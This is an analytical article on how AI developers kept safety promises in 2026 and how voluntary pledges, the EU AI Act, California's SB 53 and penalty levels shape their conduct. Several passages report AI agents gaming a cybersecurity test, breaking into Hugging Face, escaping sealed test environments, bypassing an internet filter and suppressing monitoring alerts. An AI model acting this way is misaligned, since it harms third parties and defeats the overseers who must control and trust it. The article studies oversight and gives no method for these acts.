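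The most recent grades cover companies' practices as well as their documents. Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The grades partly reflect how much a company cooperates or agrees with the institute. One of the 37 indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. The three companies that failed did not answer the survey. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the method doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

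### When a promise became expensive

Frontier developers can easily write a safety framework, so a better test of their commitment is whether they follow it when that means delaying a model.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until April. It told the news site TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental. Google had promised the White House that it would report publicly on its safety evaluations, but the wording that Wang and colleagues quote sets no deadline. Google could therefore say it had kept its promise, although people had been using the model for weeks before they could read the report. A researcher scoring Google at the end of 2025 would have given it the same point as a company that published on release day.

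Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version also introduced regular risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

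A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops development and its rivals don't, the rivals will soon have the most advanced models, and the world may be no safer. Chemical companies faced the same problem after Bhopal.

But the new condition makes the pledge weakest when governments would most want it to work. Only one company can be in the lead, so if every developer adopted the same condition, the pledge could bind at most one of them, and in a close race it would bind none. The company also judges for itself how large its lead is.

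The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the panel called this "moving the goalposts". Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

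Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a pause in frontier AI development, but no company has offered to stop first. The institute points out that this support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

### Restraint in 2026

In the same year, companies held back models even though no law required it. In April 2026, less than two months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic gave its new model Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations. Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards to the public.

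Developers showed more restraint after a series of incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's Claude models had also reached the internet from supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four such cases at Anthropic and a testing incident disclosed by Meta.

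OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

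On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training of its most capable models and any use of them with software tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). A few days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within the company's limits in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026).

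These decisions cost more than publishing a framework, but outsiders can't tell how much more. Despite the August pause, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the version before the shelved one, on 3 September. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been in OpenAI's commercial interest, since few customers would want an agent that might break into someone else's network while working for them. A model that obeyed its operators but could help someone build a weapon would be a harder test of voluntary commitments, because it would still be easy to sell.

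### Whether companies have kept the newer promises

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic has largely given one outside evaluator, METR, the access an employee would have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems. METR's staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require METR to remove narrowly defined details from its reports, but it can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly question a removal.

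Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, was already its business partner, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

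Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the permanent examiners in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The access is similar, but METR has none of the examiners' legal powers, and Anthropic could ask it to leave.

OpenAI took longer and has promised less access. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish anything it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

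In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI's description supports this, since the company offers the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says all three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. One of those two employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders.

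#### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an external auditor, and an independent committee of its board to oversee the rest. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method.

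The accord had no published deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies and agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates. The table shows companies' progress by early December on the accord's promises and the earlier ones about evaluators.

| Promise | Who made it | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
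| Embedded evaluators with employee-level access | Anthropic | No date | Largely kept with METR; other evaluators have less access |
| The same | OpenAI | No date | Agreements with four organisations, with narrower access |
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The six accord companies | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due; OpenAI says its November agreements meet its commitments under the accord |
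| Announce a process for internal controls | The six accord companies | 31 December 2026 | Not yet due |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | The six accord companies | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The six accord companies, which "will aim to" do so | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due |

Under the accord, outsiders will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, which is an improvement on the 2023 commitments. But they may not learn what the auditor finds, because the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board and none of the agreed milestones requires the company to publish the results. Wang and colleagues recommended that six months after making a commitment, companies publish a report on the actions they have taken on each point. For the accord, that would be the end of March 2027.

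### What caused the restraint

The older commitments explain little of the restraint in 2026, because the four companies that had pledged to pause had weakened or dropped those pledges before the pauses of August and September.

OpenAI's safety framework seems to have had some influence. On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the framework's "critical" level for cyber attacks, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). Because OpenAI had written the threshold in advance, it had a definite point at which to act. But this was less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI might have tightened its controls even without the framework.

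The timing suggests that the incidents were the main trigger. OpenAI stopped a training run because an agent in it had got past a filter. The companies that held back are also mostly those that had reported incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). xAI, which had also signed the Seoul commitments and faced the same laws, had not disclosed a similar incident, and it released a new model in August. This comparison involves only a few companies, and those with the most capable agents may have had more incidents to report and more reason to be careful.

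Anthropic restricted Mythos before it had disclosed any incidents, so incidents can't explain everything developers did. It acted on what its own tests had shown the model could do. This is the best evidence that a company will sometimes give up revenue without a public failure or a binding pledge, though Anthropic could have expected lawsuits and government action if criminals had used Mythos.

Expected government action probably influenced what companies wrote and signed more than what they paused. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. In June, the US government had already shown that it could act without a new AI law by using export controls to order Anthropic to suspend a newly released model. By October, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companies across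 the AI industry.

The accord may have been partly an attempt to avoid new rules. It came amid growing calls for regulation, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), and Trump praised it as self-policing. If the companies did sign to avoid regulation, Short and Toffel's finding about facilities that made commitments under threat gives some reason to doubt that the companies will follow through.

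Outsiders can only infer these motives from dates and public statements. The companies' internal papers from August and September would be better evidence, because they should show whether executives discussed their published commitments, the technical failures or the risk of new laws when they decided to pause. Neither the accord nor the companies' agreements with evaluators clearly gives outsiders a right to see those papers, but an investigator with legal power could demand them.

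## What AI developers did under binding rules

The EU's AI Act placed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Comparing how developers behaved during that year with how they have behaved since gives a rough test of what enforcement adds to a law.

### Training-data summaries before and after August 2026

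The test works best for the duty to publish a summary of each model's training data, because anyone can check whether the summary exists. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave companies many reasons to improve their security but none to publish these summaries. A burst of summaries around 2 August would therefore suggest that companies were responding to the Commission's new powers.

Companies do seem to have published a burst of summaries before the enforcement powers began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), a count by a research group in Dublin, reports that many more companies had published summaries by then. On 7 August the group had found 39 summaries and thought that about 20 models still lacked one. If each summary covered one model, about two-thirds of the models had one.

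AIAL's post gives no total for the months before, so the size of the increase is unclear. The number of summaries would also have grown without any improvement in compliance, because companies kept releasing models that needed one. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Some companies may have been slow because the Commission published that template only days before the duty began, but this alone would have spread the summaries over the year, not bunched them around the date when fines became possible.

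Many companies published summaries that contained little information. AIAL graded 38 of the summaries, and most got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. No company listed the websites it collected data from, although the template calls for this. Most companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition. OpenAI published a summary for its model GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, which may be lawful if Sol is only a modified version of Luna.

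AIAL graded the summaries against its own reading of the Act, and the Commission may accept less. WilmerHale notes that the Commission won't audit the content but can act on complaints or on alerts from its panel of scientific advisers. A company with a thin summary therefore runs little risk until somebody complains.

The result is similar to the record of the voluntary Seoul commitments, under which 12 of 20 companies published a safety framework and most of the frameworks were vague. The Seoul figure counts companies and the other counts models, but comparing them gives no sign that companies took the legal duty much more seriously than the voluntary commitments during the year when nobody could enforce it.

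The behaviour of Elon Musk's company xAI suggests that even a developer that opposes disclosure rules will file something. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law on training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). By August 2026 it had published a summary in Europe for its model Grok. AIAL points out that the summary's section on removing illegal content doesn't mention child sexual abuse material.

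#### The first information requests

The Commission soon used its new powers to request information from AI companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed training-data summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

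More than 30 companies probably had no summary, because the Office seems to have left out those already talking to it. Many of the 30 may be Chinese, since AIAL found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Tencent.

AIAL made its count before the requests went out, so the count can't show whether they worked. A second count of the same models could, if it separated the companies that received a request from those still in informal talks. That comparison would still be biased against the requests, because the Office sent them to companies that had ignored it.

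### What the Commission learned about safety incidents

Before August 2026, the Commission could inspect advanced models only if the developer agreed. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model built for cybersecurity work. At that point, Anthropic had met officials four or five times about its Mythos model but had not agreed to give them access.

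The two companies were more forthcoming about their own accidents. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's powers began, Commission officials said that both had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). So a developer will sometimes report without the threat of a fine, but both companies were about to disclose the incidents anyway and knew that the Commission would have its powers within days or weeks.

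Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that once the powers applied, a company could be fined just for refusing a request. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had answered the August questions on safety. In *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), from the Portuguese outlet ECO, she said that OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed incident reports, as the Act requires. But the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the news.

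Virkkunen offered an explanation other than concealment: the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents have been doing. If she is right, heavier penalties for failing to report would achieve little by themselves. A company has to monitor its agents before it can report on them, so an inspector should check the monitoring as well as the reports.

In October, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and on 6 November it sent more questions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. The replies arrived on 24 November, according to *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*, an article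 on the French technology site KultureGeek.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission itself said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. In the first four months, it got answers from both companies but had not announced any breach of the law or ordered either company to change anything.

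Formal proceedings would run into a legal dispute, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped while the companies were testing them, and the Act exempts some research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were contesting how far the law reaches. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official gave a compromise reading, under which the rules don't apply during testing but start to apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

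That would let the Commission investigate an escape but not inspect the test environment beforehand, which could prevent one. Article 55 of the Act gives the companies' opponents a better argument. KultureGeek says it requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce risks that arise from development, and Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to do so.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also note that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify those declarations. The Commission has a political reason to hesitate, since President Trump has accused the EU of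 using its technology laws against American companies.

### The code of practice, and Meta's refusal

The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Like its code on labelling AI-generated content, it offers voluntary guidance on meeting binding duties. Most of the leading Western developers signed it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

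If signing the code improved a company's conduct, signatories should have better safety records than Meta, which did not sign. The table shows the companies' positions on the code and the grades the Future of Life Institute gave them in July 2026.

| Developer | Position on the code | Grade for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed (as Google) | C |
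| Meta | Refused | D+ |
| Mistral | Signed | F |
| xAI | Signed only the chapter on safety and security | F |

Meta did worse than three signatories and better than two, so the grades don't clearly show that signing matters. They would be weak evidence in any case, because only Meta refused to sign, the grades partly reflect whether a company answered the institute's survey, and companies whose practices already fitted the code could sign without changing much. Serious incidents don't clearly separate signatories from Meta either. According to Punto Informatico, when Virkkunen listed developers whose agents had escaped control, she named Meta and three signatories, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

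Meta's refusal to sign the code mostly affects the Commission's work. The Commission can compare a signatory's conduct with the measures in the code, but Meta has to show that it complies in some other way, and the Commission's AI Office then has to judge whether that way is good enough.

### California's SB 53 in its first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Companies published the safety frameworks it requires more or less on time, which was easy because most already had one. Anthropic published a new framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Two months later, it dropped its pledge to pause development by changing only the voluntary document. So a company can keep its more demanding promises out of the document the state can enforce. It can also change the enforceable document, as long as it publishes the new version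 and its reasons.

#### The first alleged violation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group said that OpenAI's framework promised extra safeguards for a model with such strong hacking abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

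According to Fortune (2026), Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, and that the company should have clarified unclear rules before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

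The dispute shows that vague wording in a framework also makes it hard for a regulator to prove a breach. The Attorney General's office told Fortune, when asked about the case, that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. The Attorney General did sue OpenAI nine months later, but over the attack on Hugging Face.

#### Incident reports

Nobody outside the state government knows how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but does not have to start publishing annual summaries until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The summaries will combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so they may not show whether a particular developer complied.

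It may also miss the most publicized incidents. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a developer must report a loss of control if it results in death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face without physically hurting anybody. ZwillGen describes the definition more broadly, as including a serious risk of losing control, but the statute's wording is closer to National Law Review's description.

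A developer also has to report a model that deceives it to get round its safety controls, and this part of the definition might cover some of these cases. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether the agents' behaviour meets the legal test depends on details that OpenAI hasn't published.

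According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), SB 53 trusts companies to manage the risks, requires them to disclose evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. Ziosi et al. defend this approach as a first step but say that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and needs more capacity to test companies' claims.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

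California's strongest action so far began with an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September, Attorney General Rob Bonta sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legally binding demand for evidence. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

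California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment they could escape from, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that testing was strictly controlled. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

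The complaint also says that OpenAI, in response to the subpoenas, told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says the company refused to give details of all of these incidents and mostly sent blog posts, other public information and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office was asking the public to come forward with information even after filing the case.

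OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that no court has ruled on the allegations and that the 80 cases are incidents OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed cyber attacks.

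Bonta based the suit's two claims on older laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. These laws probably fit the case better than SB 53, which mainly punishes missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. Under the older laws, Bonta can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change how it tests models and to give up profits from unsafe testing. A violation of SB 53 could still support the unfair-practices claim, since that law also covers unlawful practices.

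The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence on whether SB 53 changed developers' conduct, but it shows that a state with no inspectors can act against a developer within months of a visible failure. In this case, Hugging Face had noticed the attack. The state would have had far more trouble with an incident that no outsider saw.

Some critics think a stricter law would have prevented the attack. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required outside audits. Calvin told Mission Local that California could have used the extra time to set up such audits and prevent losses of control of this kind. This is possible, but the audits would have begun only in 2026, and an auditor would still have had to notice a flaw that OpenAI's own engineers had missed.

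### New York City's law on hiring software

Most AI laws are too new for researchers to have measured compliance. New York City's Local Law 144, enforceable since July 2023, is an exception. It covers employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for a job or promotion. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias each year, and they must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

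For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found that 18 employers had posted audit results and 13 had posted notices to candidates.

Some employers that published no audit don't use such software, so the 5% that published one aren't the only employers that obeyed the law. More importantly, the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. The researchers called the absence of an audit "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether the employer broke the law, has no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't apply.

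The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did little to find out. It relied mainly on complaints, and New York's state comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's hotline, operators sent three-quarters of them to the wrong place. Few applicants would have known what to complain about, because software can reject them without their knowledge.

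The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These may not all be real violations, but the large gap suggests that the department missed most violations, which nobody would have known without the second review.

Frontier developers have less room to declare themselves exempt, because the thresholds in SB 53 and the AI Act use computing power, which is easier to measure than a tool's influence on a manager's decision. But developers covered by these rules still sometimes decide for themselves whether a particular requirement applies. OpenAI decided that GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need the extra safeguards, and it may have decided that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't need its own data summary.

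### The order to suspend Claude Fable 5

The fastest compliance of 2026 followed an order that was not based on an AI safety law. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter came from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and reached Anthropic at 5.21 pm, according to the technology site All Things How. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off late that evening.

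The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for exports that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. It has often sent such letters to companies that sell computer chips to China. The breadth of this order was new, because it applied to every foreign national in the world, including those living in the US and those working for Anthropic.

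Anthropic went further than the order required by cutting off Americans too, presumably because it couldn't check every user's nationality. Its other models kept running. The government seems to have been concerned about a method of getting round the restricted models' safeguards. Anthropic obeyed but publicly disagreed, saying that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models shared them.

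Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered software and technical knowledge as well as goods, and that a frontier model is the kind of technology with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Just Security objects that the order's secrecy kept other developers from learning what the threat was or how to avoid a similar order. The secrecy also fed speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February.

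The restrictions lasted about a month at most. White, a reporter for the privacy association IAPP, writes that the US had recently decided to drop them when Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee on 14 July.

Anthropic obeyed this order within hours, but many developers hadn't published a training-data summary a year after the EU required one. The order named one company and one action, anyone could check compliance by trying to use the models, and breaching export controls can be a crime. The duty to publish a summary applied to dozens of companies, let them decide how much to write, and carried no penalty for the first year.

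One case can't show which of these differences mattered most. Anthropic also had other reasons to avoid a fight with the US government, which buys AI and could have imposed further restrictions. But the case shows that a developer can withdraw a frontier model from all its customers in an evening, so a regulator that orders a suspension doesn't need to allow weeks for technical reasons. The Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, and its orders could be just as easy to check. It should publish its reasons for any such order, because OSHA's unpublicised inspections had no measurable effect on neighbouring firms, and other AI developers would learn just as little from a secret order.

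## How large penalties must be, and in what order to use them

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a decision in which offenders compare what they gain with what they risk. For a company that weighs only money, this gives a simple condition. If G is its gain from breaking a rule, p the probability that the authorities catch and penalise it, and F the penalty, the company complies when

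p × F ≥ G

Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping a safety test, and the regulator penalises one such violation in five. The penalty must then be at least $100 million ÷ 0.2 = $500 million. With a smaller penalty, the developer would still profit on average from skipping the test.

A large developer could realistically gain $100 million by skipping a test, because doing so can bring a release forward. In September 2026 Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion. That unaudited figure works out at about $1.3 billion a week. If a test delayed a model by a week and cost the company 7–8% of that week's revenue, skipping it would be worth about $100 million.

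Taking back the gain from a violation doesn't deter developers if it happens only some of the time. A developer that gains $100 million per violation and has to give it up one time in five still keeps $80 million on average. California's lawsuit seeks any profits OpenAI made from unsafe testing, along with substantial civil penalties. Giving up the profits would not deter a calculating company unless the state also won those penalties.

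Becker noticed that a government can trade the size of a penalty against the chance of detection. A penalty of $2 billion with a one-in-twenty chance of detection deters as much as $500 million with a one-in-five chance, and a larger fine costs the government less than more inspectors. But there is a limit to how high any legislature will set a fine, and most AI laws set fines far below the amounts in this example.

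### What the laws and bills allow

The table compares maximum penalties with annual revenue of $70 billion. The last column shows the largest gain that each penalty could deter if the regulator penalised one violation in five. The figures for daily penalties are for a single violation lasting 30 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Equivalent in revenue | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|
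| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 7.5 minutes | $200,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act; Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 22.5 minutes for a later violation | $600,000 |
| Schatz–Warner bill (US Senate) | $250,000 per violation per day | 56 minutes ($7.5 million) | $1.5 million |
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York bill) | $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | 11 hours at the higher rate ($90 million) | $18 million |
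| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 11 days ($2.1 billion) | $420 million |

Only the EU's maximum exceeds the $500 million penalty in the example.

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as published by Public.Law, the penalty depends on how severe the violation is, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, and covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and a developer's failure to follow its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report safety incidents, according to National Law Review, but this section sets no penalty for them if they don't.

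Legislators in both California and New York started with higher maximum penalties. SB 53's maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York reduced its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) says the governor pushed for the reduction and calls the remaining stakes modest. The original amounts were also modest, since a $30 million penalty with a one-in-five chance of being imposed deters only violations that gain the developer up to $6 million.

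A court could impose a larger penalty by counting many violations separately, but it would need to count 500 to reach $500 million in California, or 168 in New York. OpenAI has told California that it lost control of agents more than 80 times. Even if each had been a separate violation of SB 53, the maximum penalty would be a little over $80 million.

New York has one rule that resembles a licence. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, and Morrison Foerster explains that a large developer without a current filing may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The penalty for breaking the rule is $1,000 a day, which a company with $70 billion in annual revenue takes in about every half second, plus any unpaid fees.

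In Illinois, a developer that fails to get the required outside audit can face the same penalties as one that fails to report an incident, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the framework and audit requirements don't begin until January 2028, a year after the rest of the law.

The EU's maximum fine can lag behind a fast-growing company's revenue, because the European Commission's *Article 101* bases it on turnover in the preceding financial year. If a company's revenue had tripled to $70 billion in a year, the maximum would be about $700 million, not $2.1 billion. The fine must be proportionate, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission hasn't yet fined a developer under the Act, so companies have to guess how much of the maximum it would impose.

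#### The federal bills

Several bills in Congress would charge by the day, so a company would pay more the longer it took to correct a violation. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced in September would charge $250,000 a day, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At that rate, the penalty for a single violation would take about five and a half years to reach $500 million.

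The Hawley–Blumenthal bill sets a minimum fine instead of a maximum. According to the text on Congress.wiki, a company that deploys an advanced system without taking part in federal testing would be fined at least $1 million a day. For a company with revenue of $70 billion a year, that is about half of one percent of daily revenue, although Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* considers it high enough to hurt even the largest companies. If a new model earned the company an extra $10 million a day, it would gladly pay the minimum. A court could set a higher fine, but this would deter the company only if it expected the court to do so.

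The size of a penalty can depend heavily on whether it is charged per violation or per day, and reports of another draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, differ on this. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports a penalty of $1 million per violation. Roll Call, apparently describing the same draft, reports up to $1 million per day. For a single violation lasting 30 days, the maximum penalty in Roll Call's version would be 30 times as large.

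### Where the formula fails

A penalty large enough, by this formula, to make a violation unprofitable may still not make a company take enough care, because the company may be unable to pay for the harm it could cause. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, after a 1986 article by Steven Shavell. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, and its next model has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so spending $1 billion to remove the risk would be well worth it. But the company can lose no more than $500 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it would skip the precaution if it considered only money.

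A larger fine after the catastrophe wouldn't change this, since the company would already be bankrupt. The regulator has to penalise the missing precaution before anything goes wrong, while the company still has assets to lose. That is the main argument for penalising breaches of duties such as testing and reporting, even when they have hurt nobody.

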